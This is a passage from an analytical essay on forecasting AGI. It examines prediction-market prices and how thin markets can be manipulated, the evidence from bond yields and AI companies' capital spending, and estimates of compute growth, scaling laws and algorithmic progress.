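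An exchange can narrow the band of prices at which a trader does nothing by paying interest on open positions, as Kalshi has done. If the interest equals what the trader could earn elsewhere, the band disappears. If the exchange pays 3% a year on the purchase price and the trader could earn 4%, the band for a 50% belief over ten years shrinks to 44 to 56 cents. Interest helps much less when the trader would otherwise hold shares and expects them to return 10% a year. Even if the exchange pays 4%, that trader's band runs from 24 to 76 cents. People who expect AGI soon often expect AI companies' shares to do very well, so interest at the rate of a savings account may not attract the people whose opinions matter most.

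A loan against the position would give the trader money for other investments, but it helps only if those investments earn more than the interest on the loan, as when someone borrows at 5% to earn 10%. Lenders would also be cautious, since a share that may end up worth nothing is poor security.

Selling early frees a trader's money sooner, but thinking the price is wrong isn't enough to make it work. The trader must also expect other people to change their minds, perhaps because of news such as an impressive model launch. Suppose a trader buys at 40 cents and expects to sell at 50 within a year. The next buyer still has to wait the remaining nine years. If that buyer also believes the probability is 50% and can also earn 4% a year elsewhere, they will pay at most 35 cents.

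### What a dollar is worth after AGI

AGI might also change what the winnings are worth, and interest payments can't correct for that. If AGI makes most goods nearly free, an extra dollar will buy little that its owner doesn't already have, and if AGI kills everyone, a winning share will be worthless.

Let a dollar in a world with AGI be worth *k* times as much to the trader as a dollar in a world without it. Leave interest aside and suppose YES costs *y*. With probability *p* the trader gains 1 − *y* dollars, each worth *k*. With probability 1 − *p* the trader loses *y* dollars at their ordinary value. The bet breaks even when *pk*(1 − *y*) = (1 − *p*)*y*, which gives

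*y* = *pk*/(*pk* + 1 − *p*).

A trader who thinks AGI is 30% likely and expects dollars to be worth half as much after it arrives has *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.5. The break-even price is 0.15/0.85, or about 18 cents. An outsider who reads that price as a probability would put the chance of AGI at 18% instead of the trader's 30%.

The distortion can also push the price a trader will pay above her probability. A translator who expects AGI to end her career will need money more in that world, so her *k* might be 2. At the same 30% probability, she would pay up to 46 cents, because the contract works as insurance. Somebody who expects to invest the winnings at enormous returns also has a *k* above 1. Traders have different values of *k*, and outsiders can't observe them, so nobody can reliably correct a market price for this.

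The effect should be weaker for Kalshi's and Polymarket's contracts because they track AGI poorly. If a start-up falsely claims to have built AGI in 2027, the value of a dollar won't change. Only announcements that come with real AGI have a *k* far from 1. A contract on AGI itself would have the full distortion, so rules that tracked AGI more closely would make the price harder to interpret. Manifold mostly avoids the problem because it uses play money, and its users trade for fun and reputation.

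### Reading a median off several deadlines

A single contract gives the chance that an event happens by one date. If an exchange lists the same event with several deadlines, each price is the chance that the event happens by that deadline, and the median is the date at which the prices cross 50 cents. The difference between two neighbouring prices is the chance that the event happens between those deadlines.

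Kalshi's OpenAI contracts give a 29% chance before 2028 and a 46% chance before 2030, a rise of about 17 percentage points over two years. If the chance kept rising at that pace, it would pass 50% around the middle of 2030, but that date is an extrapolation that traders haven't bet on.

For the any-company contracts, the median is earlier than the first deadline in the table, because an announcement before 2029 was priced at 64 cents. If that probability is spread evenly from June 2026 onwards, the cumulative probability reaches 50% by the middle of 2028. The March prices give roughly the same date. Leaving out the odd April contract, they were 48 cents for July 2028 and 56 cents for January 2029, which puts the median in August 2028. This is the median date for a company claiming to have AGI, and by the argument above it could be far earlier than the median date for AGI.

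The prices for longer deadlines look less believable. The any-company prices rise by 7 points for 2029 but only 2 for 2030. If nobody has made an announcement by the start of 2029, the prices imply a 19% chance of one that year (7 out of the remaining 36). If 2029 also passes without one, the implied chance for 2030 is 7% (2 out of 29). Judging by the width of the no-trade band, I think the more likely explanation is that few people bother to correct a price that won't settle for over four years, though traders may instead expect the term "AGI" to go out of fashion.

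This method works only for contracts with the same rules. Polymarket's 12% before 2027 is for OpenAI alone, while Kalshi's 64% before 2029 is for any company, which explains most of the 52-point rise over those two years. Kalshi's contract also gives 73% before 2031, but Manifold's traders gave 50% by 2036. The chance that something has happened by a given date cannot fall as the date gets later. The apparent fall here comes from comparing Kalshi's contract, which is about announcements of AGI, with Manifold's market, which is about AGI itself.

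### Thin markets and manipulation

A price also depends on who is trading and how much they have at stake. By June 2026, 504 traders had exchanged about $78,000 on Polymarket's 2026 contract in 3,371 transactions, an average of $23 per transaction, according to Struct. The trades that Struct lists ranged from $1.61 to about $50. Within about an hour, YES shares traded at prices from 10.6 to 12 cents, on orders of 15 shares. Kalshi's OpenAI contracts had drawn more, about $810,000 in total. These totals overstate how much traders have at stake, because volume counts a share again each time somebody resells it. Open interest, the number of contracts still outstanding, is a better measure.

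Other questions about AI attract far more money. One Polymarket contract on the timing of Anthropic's stock market listing had drawn $6 million by 28 October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026). That is almost 80 times the volume of the AGI contract in June. The Information reported nearly $10 million in bets on the release of a single OpenAI model. Those contracts settle soon and on plain facts, which suits professional traders.

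Traders on AGI contracts may not know much about when AGI will arrive. The people best placed to predict an OpenAI announcement work at OpenAI, and Kalshi bars anyone with material non-public information from trading its any-company contract. The Information described companies "scrambling" to stop employees from betting on what they learn at work. Such bans are fair to other traders, but when they work, they keep the best information out of the price. This matters less for a distant deadline such as 2035, because nobody has inside information about events that far ahead.

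In a thin market, one person can move the price without meaning to mislead anyone. On Manifold's 2025 market, a single bet of 500 units of play money lowered the probability from 23% to 15%. Someone trying to mislead people, perhaps to make AGI look close while raising money for an AI company, could also move the price on Polymarket for a modest sum, since the outstanding offers on its 2026 contract totaled about $9,000 in June.

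Defenders of prediction markets reply that traders can profit by correcting a false price. Suppose a manipulator pushes that contract from 12 cents to 20, and a better-informed trader still believes the probability is 12%. A NO share now costs 80 cents and, if the trader is right, pays 88 cents on average, a gain of 10% in about seven months. Other traders should rush to buy NO, which pushes the price back down at the manipulator's expense. This argument is strong for a large market with a near deadline, and it is the main reason to take such prices seriously.

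The incentive to correct a wrong price is much weaker for the AGI contracts. A trader who put $2,000 into correcting that price would expect to make about $200, with a 12% chance of losing everything. A hobbyist might accept that, but $200 won't pay a professional to study AI. On contracts with long deadlines, traders may have nothing to gain. If every informed trader put the chance of an announcement before 2031 at 75%, and Kalshi paid no interest, none of them would trade at any price between 63 and 79 cents. Somebody could then move the price within that range for as long as they liked.

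A more direct way to cheat is to cause the event. Any company that meets Kalshi's press requirement could buy YES cheaply and then announce that it has achieved AGI. Kalshi's ban on trading with inside information covers this, and for a company like OpenAI the damage to its reputation would far outweigh the winnings. A small company with less to lose might still be tempted, but there is so little money in the market that the company would struggle to buy enough shares to make the lie worthwhile.

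## What interest rates imply about AGI

Contracts on AGI attract too little money to keep their prices accurate, but investors trade trillions of dollars of government bonds and lose a lot if they misjudge long-term growth. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposed using the bond market to forecast transformative AI. The paper considers a good outcome, in which the economy grows by more than 30% a year, and a bad one, human extinction. People who expect to be much richer soon, or to die, have little reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract lenders. Expecting either outcome should therefore raise real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting inflation.

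### From growth to interest rates

Suppose somebody is deciding whether to spend a dollar now or lend it for a year at a real interest rate *r*, which would give them *e*<sup>*r*</sup> dollars next year. If their spending grows at a rate *g*, they will be richer by then and an extra dollar will matter less to them. Economists usually assume that its value falls by a factor of *e*<sup>*θg*</sup>, where *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. (If *θ* is 1, someone twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much.) People are also impatient, which reduces the value of next year's dollar by a further factor of *e*<sup>*ρ*</sup>. Lending is just worthwhile when the interest makes up for both, so *e*<sup>*r*</sup> = *e*<sup>*ρ*</sup> × *e*<sup>*θg*</sup>, or

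*r* = *ρ* + *θg*.

With *ρ* = 1% and *θ* = 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. The second figure depends heavily on *θ*, which economists usually set between 0.5 and 5. Over that range, 30% growth implies rates from 16% to 151%.

A risk of death raises interest rates in the same way as extra impatience. If there is a yearly chance *δ* that nobody will be alive to collect the money, the rate becomes roughly *ρ* + *θg* + *δ*. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would raise the 3% rate to 8%.

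The yield on a long bond averages the rates for all the years until it repays. If everyone knew that AGI would raise growth from 2% to 30% in ten years' time, a 10-year bond would still yield 3%, but a 30-year bond would yield (10 × 3% + 20 × 31%)/30, or about 22%.

Real traders are unsure whether AGI will ever arrive, which greatly reduces the effect. The table applies the same rule to bonds that make a single payment at maturity, and assumes that AGI arrives either on the stated date or never.

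| What traders believe | 10-year yield | 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 3% | 3% |
| AGI in five years, for certain | 17% | 26% |
| 50% chance of AGI in five years | 7.7% | 5.3% |
| 10% chance of AGI in five years | 3.8% | 3.4% |

A bond's price is the average of what it would be worth in each possible future. Without AGI, a promise of one dollar in 30 years is worth 41 cents today. With AGI in five years, it is worth almost nothing, because its owner will be so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the bond is worth about 20 cents, which gives a yield of 5.3%. So a 30-year yield far below 31% doesn't mean that traders dismiss AGI.

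### Growth expectations and the yields of 2026

Chow and colleagues compared 10-year real interest rates with professional forecasters' 10-year growth expectations, using surveys that covered 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of 0.53 across their estimates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth.

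This is good evidence that the link exists but weak evidence about AGI. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes. A planned test of cause and effect, based on news about patents, was unfinished in the November 2023 version of the paper. At the average estimate, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 percentage points to real rates, but expected growth in the data never came close to 30%. The evidence on the risk of death comes mostly from individuals. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives.

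When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first posted the argument online in January 2023, real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

Rates have risen since. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75% on 31 March 2026, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms. He thought this rate ruled out only a strong belief in explosive growth soon, and that growth of 5% a year would be hard to detect in interest rates. The table's arithmetic supports his caution. If the 30-year rate would have been 1.75% without AGI, the extra percentage point would allow for a 26% chance of explosive growth within a few years.

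A better test is the rate investors expect on a five-year loan starting in five years, since it leaves out the ordinary years before and the distant ones after. In May 2026 this rate, which covers 2031 to 2036, was about 2%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh*. Under the simple rule, even a 10% chance that growth jumps to 30% by 2031 would add about 1.6 points to the rate, and a 50% chance would add more than 9 points.

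"Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?" (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) reports that estimates of the long-run real interest rate in the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. If AI caused the whole increase, it would correspond to roughly a 6% chance of 30% growth by 2031. A Reuters columnist says AI investment and expected productivity have lifted rates, while Halperin thinks the rise is probably due mainly to the fight against inflation and partly to borrowing by technology companies.

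The Metaculus crowd, by contrast, gives general AI a 50% chance of arriving by November 2030. Bond traders could accept that date and still expect ordinary growth, because a system can pass Metaculus's tests years before it transforms the economy. But if the simple rule is right, they can't consistently believe both that AGI will probably arrive by 2031 and that it will immediately cause explosive growth.

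### Yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that yields on US government bonds fell around the release of major AI models. If AGI raises interest rates, yields should instead rise when a new model makes it look closer. The latest version of the study, from July 2026, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Much of the fall came in the two or three weeks before a release, possibly because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

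To check whether the fall in yields could be due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured how yields changed around them. After they corrected for testing many maturities, the fall was statistically significant over 15 trading days on either side of a release (*p* = 0.04) but not over 30 (*p* = 0.13). A second test, which shifted the yields in time instead of drawing new dates, gave weaker results (*p* = 0.08 and 0.15).

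The economists also split the releases by whether Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13). Yields fell significantly only around the releases where the date moved earlier (*p* = 0.007 over the shorter window and 0.04 over the longer one). This makes coincidence less likely, and the pattern remained when they dropped any one, two or three releases, though it sometimes lost significance. But more than half of the 30 releases were in 2025, when the windows overlap so much that the effects of one release are hard to separate from those of the next. The split is also noisy, because a few dozen forecasters can move the Metaculus median.

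Christensen and Rudebusch, using a different measure, also found that the long-run real rate fell around AI releases. They added up the changes in four estimates of the rate over three-day windows around the releases and got a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. AI news therefore doesn't explain the rate's rise since 2020, which they call a puzzle.

The simplest explanation for the fall in yields, that new AI models made investors expect less growth, is hard to believe because the implied drop in growth is so large. In Andrews and Farboodi's basic model, each release would have had to lower expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or about 1.5 points over all 30 releases. That is most of the American economy's normal yearly growth.

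Under the basic model, investors could also have become less worried about extinction, or less hopeful of a world so rich that money stops mattering. The yearly chance of one or the other would have had to fall by 2.9 points in total. But by the simple rule, the real rate should be higher than the yearly risk of extinction, and the American 10-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. Investors are therefore unlikely to have priced in a risk large enough to fall by 2.9 points.

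Yields could also fall while growth expectations rise. If AI makes the rich richer, and they save more of their income than other people do, the extra savings push rates down. The economists Kung, Lustig and Paron, who raise the puzzle in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose that AI could also lower yields by increasing tax revenue and so making government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this because the price of insurance against an American default showed no strong pattern around the releases.

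Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but with so few releases this is only a guess.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Their results suggest that bond investors pay attention to AI, but a fall of a tenth of a point could also reflect fairly ordinary changes in profits and savings.

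### Why yields might stay low before AGI

Many investors may never have thought about AGI. Chow and colleagues argue that households don't need to anticipate it, as long as the people who trade in financial markets do. Halperin adds that investors look decades ahead, and cites a widely read February 2026 essay that imagined mass layoffs by 2028. Share prices reportedly fell after it appeared. But reacting to a vivid story about the next two years is easier than pricing in a kind of growth that has never happened.

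The investors who expect AGI may not have enough money to move the market. They can bet against bonds by borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later at a lower price. If the 30-year real rate rose from 2.75% to 5.3%, a bond with a single payment in 30 years would lose about half its value. They could collect their profit before AGI arrived, which is an important advantage over an event contract that pays only afterwards. But other investors might take years to reach the same view. If the rate fell by half a point in the meantime, the same bond would gain about 16% and its lender would demand more collateral, so a sensible investor would keep the bet small.

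A more serious problem is that the gains from AGI may go to only a few people. Interest rates depend on the prospects of the people who buy bonds, and they may not share in the growth. An office worker who expects AI to take her job in 2031 has reason to save more now, even if the economy is about to boom. Chow and colleagues point to a standard model in which unequal risks lower interest rates but don't change how rates respond to growth. That result assumes that people's individual risks are unrelated to total output, which would be false if AI replaced workers while output soared.

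Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. An earlier model of his produced rates of up to 16%, and Blockworks quotes him as saying that the two "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". If he is right, a low yield on its own is weak evidence against AGI.

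Uncertainty about growth lowers rates too, because people save in case things go badly. When growth varies around its average in a bell curve with variance *V*, the rule becomes

*r* = *ρ* + *θg* − ½*θ*<sup>2</sup>*V*.

Chow and colleagues accept that this term could outweigh faster growth. With *θ* = 1, though, growth would need an enormous standard deviation, about 75 percentage points a year, to cancel the effect of a jump from 2% to 30%. Uncertainty about whether AGI will come at all matters more, and is why the figures in the table's 50% row are so much lower than those in the row for certainty.

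People might also value extra money just as much after growth has made them richer. If AI keeps inventing things that people badly want, such as treatments for ageing, a rich person in 2040 may value another dollar as much as a poorer person does today. Chow and colleagues concede that interest rates needn't rise in that case, but point out that a risk of extinction would still raise them.

### Company spending as a forecast

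Expectations of AGI are harder to infer from share prices than from interest rates. Extinction would make shares worthless, so good and bad outcomes pull their prices in opposite directions. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate that investors use to discount them. The company that builds AGI may also not be publicly traded.

Spending by AI companies avoids some of these problems, because a company that builds a data centre is betting that people will pay to use it. Sarma and colleagues call such investment "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) try to infer what the companies expect from how much they invest. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. Company forecasts and analysts'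 estimates put it at about $755 billion in 2026, or 2.4% of American GDP, and Wachter and Wachter expect $1.09 trillion in 2027.

In Wachter and Wachter's model, the amount of equipment a company wants is proportional to how productive it expects to be. For the planned spending to break even, productivity in the AI sector has to rise to about 2.7 times its old level. This alone would add 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. The total reaches 58 points if two more booms of the same size follow. Wachter and Wachter assumed a 50% chance of a boom in each of two later years to represent the wide range of industry forecasts. They didn't infer those booms from the investment data, so only the 5-point figure comes directly from the five companies' spending.

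These forecasts are consistent with the bond market. Wachter and Wachter expect long-run growth of about 7% a year, but with so much uncertainty that the rate on safe loans rises by only about half a percentage point. An increase that small would be hard to distinguish from the effects of other things that move interest rates.

The bigger weakness is the assumption that companies invest because they expect the new equipment to pay for itself. They may invest mainly because they fear falling behind. Suppose a company can spend $100 billion on a project with a 20% chance of earning $300 billion. On average the project loses $40 billion. But if the company stays out, its rivals will take $50 billion of its existing business, so investing is the smaller loss. An observer who ignored the rivals would conclude that the company saw at least a 33% chance of success.

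A company can be confident of making money without expecting AGI, because it could earn a good return by selling assistants and coding tools much like today's to many more customers. Companies can also be wrong together, as they were in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when investment peaked at about 1.5% of American GDP and many of the firms that had borrowed to build networks later went bankrupt.

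## Effective compute and how fast it grows

Companies' spending on AI also affects compute-based forecasts. These forecasts assume that AI gets more capable as effective compute rises, that forecasters can estimate how much effective compute AGI needs, and that they can project growth up to that amount. Estimates of the amount differ enormously. Even with an exact figure, forecasters could not predict a date if capability stopped rising with compute or if they could not tell how fast compute will grow.

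Effective compute counts both the operations that go into training a model and how well the developer uses them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute multiplied by a gain in efficiency. Training compute is the money spent multiplied by the number of operations a dollar buys, so

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

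Algorithmic efficiency is relative to a base year. Suppose a developer spends $500 million on training at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per dollar, which buys 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If 2023 methods would have needed ten times as much compute to produce an equally good model, the effective compute is 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 2023 terms.

The growth rates multiply in the same way. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), puts yearly growth at 1.5 times for hardware, 2.5 times for investment and 3 times for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10 and call conservative.

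### Spending and chips

The cost of training a frontier language model rises 3.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. Together these give growth of 5.2 times a year. That agrees well with the growth in training compute itself, which Epoch AI puts at 5 times a year since 2020. (Genewein and colleagues' 2.5 is lower than 3.5 because it covers all investment in AI hardware, while Epoch AI's figure covers only the most expensive training runs.)

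Researchers usually estimate a language model's training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 10<sup>12</sup> parameters and 10<sup>13</sup> tokens takes 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Many developers keep these numbers secret, so outsiders guess them. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows 4 to 6 times per year (90% interval). Over five years, the low end would multiply training compute by about 1,000 and the high end by about 7,800.

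The long trend may also hide a recent slowdown. Epoch AI's summary of its findings, from July 2026 or later, still lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Had the record kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by July 2026. Companies may have trained larger models without disclosing it, but Epoch AI's newsletter also said in February 2026 that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

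Chips are the steadiest of the three factors. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades, though the rate can be quite different over a year or two. Epoch AI found almost no improvement in the chips companies were buying until mid-2024, and then roughly a doubling as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most of the spending.

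### What scaling laws predict

Forecasters expect capability to rise with compute mainly because of scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to training runs of different sizes. These laws usually predict loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is high when it gave the actual token a low probability. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a widely used law for the loss *L*:

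*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>.

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because the next word in a text can't always be predicted. The two fractions shrink as the model and its training data grow.

Loss falls predictably but slowly as compute increases. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models and found that the part of the loss above *E* was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093. Ten times the compute removes about 19% of that part, and halving it takes about 1,700 times the compute. An earlier study using different data found an exponent of −0.154, which would mean that halving it takes about 90 times the compute. Sarma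 and colleagues count the regularity of scaling laws among the inputs that give AGI forecasts predictive value.

The formula doesn't give the loss at which a model would count as AGI, though. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and no one knows how far it would have to fall before a model could run a laboratory or a law firm.

Benchmark scores are closer to what people care about, and they also rise with compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and found that ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. At that rate, a model that scored 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute and 83% with a hundred times.

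Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to scale, which strongly supports the premise that compute drives capability. But their comparison probably exaggerates the role of compute. Its best early model is Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4. Training compute grows by a factor of almost 5,000 from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, whereas Epoch AI's trend would give a factor of about 13 over the same period. Across all 809 models, scale explained only 32% of the differences in scores.

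*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) tests whether such relationships last. It estimates the best score that earlier generations of models could reach with a given amount of compute, then checks those estimates against later models. On four of six benchmarks, the error stayed below 2%. In mathematics, though, the best score for a given amount of compute kept rising, so a forecast based on the older models would have been too low.

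### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate it as the improvement that doesn't come from extra compute, much as economists infer productivity growth from output growth that doesn't come from extra workers and machines. It is by far the least certain of the three factors. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

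The most common figure, a threefold gain per year, comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They compared how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text. They fitted a scaling law that treats each year of better methods as equivalent to using a larger model and more data. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

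One weakness is the assumption that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. If companies with better methods also trained larger models, the two advantages are hard to separate statistically. Epoch AI's newsletter reports an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the true rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower, and calls the criticism potentially devastating. After an update to the data, the 95% interval for the yearly gain runs from 1.5 to 64 times.

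Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got 6 times a year by a different route. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score *C* and related it to training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

The slope *k* measures how much capability extra compute adds, and *b* rises as methods improve. Comparing models that Meta trained with the same recipe at different sizes gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To match one year's rise without better methods, a developer would have to multiply compute by *e*<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6.

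That result is very sensitive to *k*. If added compute raises capability less than the average suggests, better methods must account for more of the progress. The Llama 2 models alone give an estimate of 4 times a year, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give 20. Including statistical error, the range is 1 to 50, so an estimate for the whole field depends heavily on 12 models from one company.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest of the well-known estimates. For each of several benchmark scores, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of about 60 in an average weighted by his own judgement. The method is noisy, and individual lines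 in the full version fall by anything from 2 to 30,000 times a year. A critic suspected that two unusually inefficient models were driving the result. Removing them lowered the average to 44 and left the median at 16. The critic's own forecast for the following year was a 13-fold fall, so the two didn't disagree by much.

The larger problem for AGI forecasts is that this method measures how quickly other developers can catch up with a capability that already exists. They can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for 3% of its training compute, but the larger model had to be trained first. AGI forecasts depend on how much advances in method improve the most capable models, and distillation from weaker models probably contributes much less to that.

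Some estimates are much lower. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* examines a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, with the data held constant. The contest records, combined with progress before the contest began, imply a gain of 1.6× a year. Better data and better use of it might raise the figure to 2.2×.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year | Range |
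|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | A small model trained to a fixed loss on fixed data | 1.6 times | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro scores, late 2022 to early 2025 | About 3.5 times (7.5 over the whole period) | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The most capable models on 38 benchmarks | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
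| Epoch AI's newsletter | The author's best guess for all kinds of training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | The cheapest model to reach a given score, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The low ones leave out most improvements in data, and the 2024 study leaves out everything developers do after a model has learned to predict text. The high ones include distillation and training aimed at particular benchmarks. For the most capable models, 3- to 10-fold a year seems a reasonable working range, but the evidence doesn't exclude figures well outside it.

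### Whether the gains depend on scale

All of this assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption by removing improvements from small modern models and measuring how much extra compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10, and adding estimates from other studies kept the total below a factor of 100. That is far less than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023.

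Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to two changes that save more compute at larger scales. The more important was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer needed 6 times less compute than an LSTM in runs of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If the trend holds up to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which the researchers take as the training compute of a notable model in 2023 (the largest runs used far more), the Transformer needs about 350 times less. The other change was a better division of compute between model size and data, which reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the total gain of 3,360 times that the researchers could reconstruct.

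If this is right, much of what looks like a steady stream of inventions comes from using a few old ones at ever larger scale, and algorithmic progress would slow whenever growth in compute slowed. For example, a series of growing Transformers with one further refinement gets 63% more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs, but shows no progress over time when measured against Transformers without the refinement, because it is always exactly twice as efficient as they are.

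The evidence for this is far from conclusive. The largest experiments used about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate the trend by four or five orders of magnitude. The experiments also didn't test better data, which may explain most of the recent gains, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. If AI did improve in the year to February 2026 with little growth in training compute, scale can't explain all of the progress.

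*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains favoured large training runs but offers another explanation. Developers were scaling up at the time, so they may have found methods that work best at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do.

### Compute spent after pre-training

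Scaling laws describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow it with a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They publish little about how much compute this takes, so estimates of algorithmic progress mostly leave out this stage of training.

Reinforcement learning has also weakened the link between training compute and capability. GPT-5 was much more capable than GPT-4.5 but used less training compute, because OpenAI had concentrated on further training of a smaller model, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A forecaster who looked only at training compute would have expected GPT-5 to be less capable, and one who uses effective compute has to record a sudden jump in efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models,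 which work through a problem at length before they answer, did as well on some science and mathematics tests as non-reasoning models would with about ten times as much pre-training compute.

Part of that gain isn't a saving in total compute, because reasoning models use more compute for every answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this inference-time scaling as a separate way to improve a model after training. A hypothetical example shows how it distorts efficiency measured by training compute. Model A takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train and 10<sup>14</sup> to answer a question. Model B takes only 10<sup>25</sup> to train but 10<sup>16</sup> to answer, and the two score equally well. By training compute, B is ten times as efficient. After ten billion questions, though, B has used 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in total, more than A's 1.01 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

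The distortion matters for AGI because a company might reach a milestone by letting a model think for a very long time. Such a system could exist years before anyone could afford to run it widely. A definition that limits the cost of AGI relative to human workers, as the Forecasting Research Institute's does, might exclude it at first.

### Whether current methods lack something

Critics of compute-based forecasts argue that today's methods lack something that more compute won't supply, perhaps the ability to keep learning on the job or to pick up an unfamiliar skill from a few examples, as people do. If they are right, loss could keep falling as predicted without AGI ever arriving.

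Effective compute is a poor tool for settling this because it treats every advance as a reduction in the compute needed to get the same result. If a new method let AI do things that no amount of compute could have achieved with older methods, the efficiency gain would be infinite. Even for ordinary advances, the comparison is with a training run that nobody carried out, such as training a gigantic model with the methods of 2012.

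Defenders reply that AI keeps doing things critics thought it couldn't. Genewein and colleagues list recent examples, including an OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

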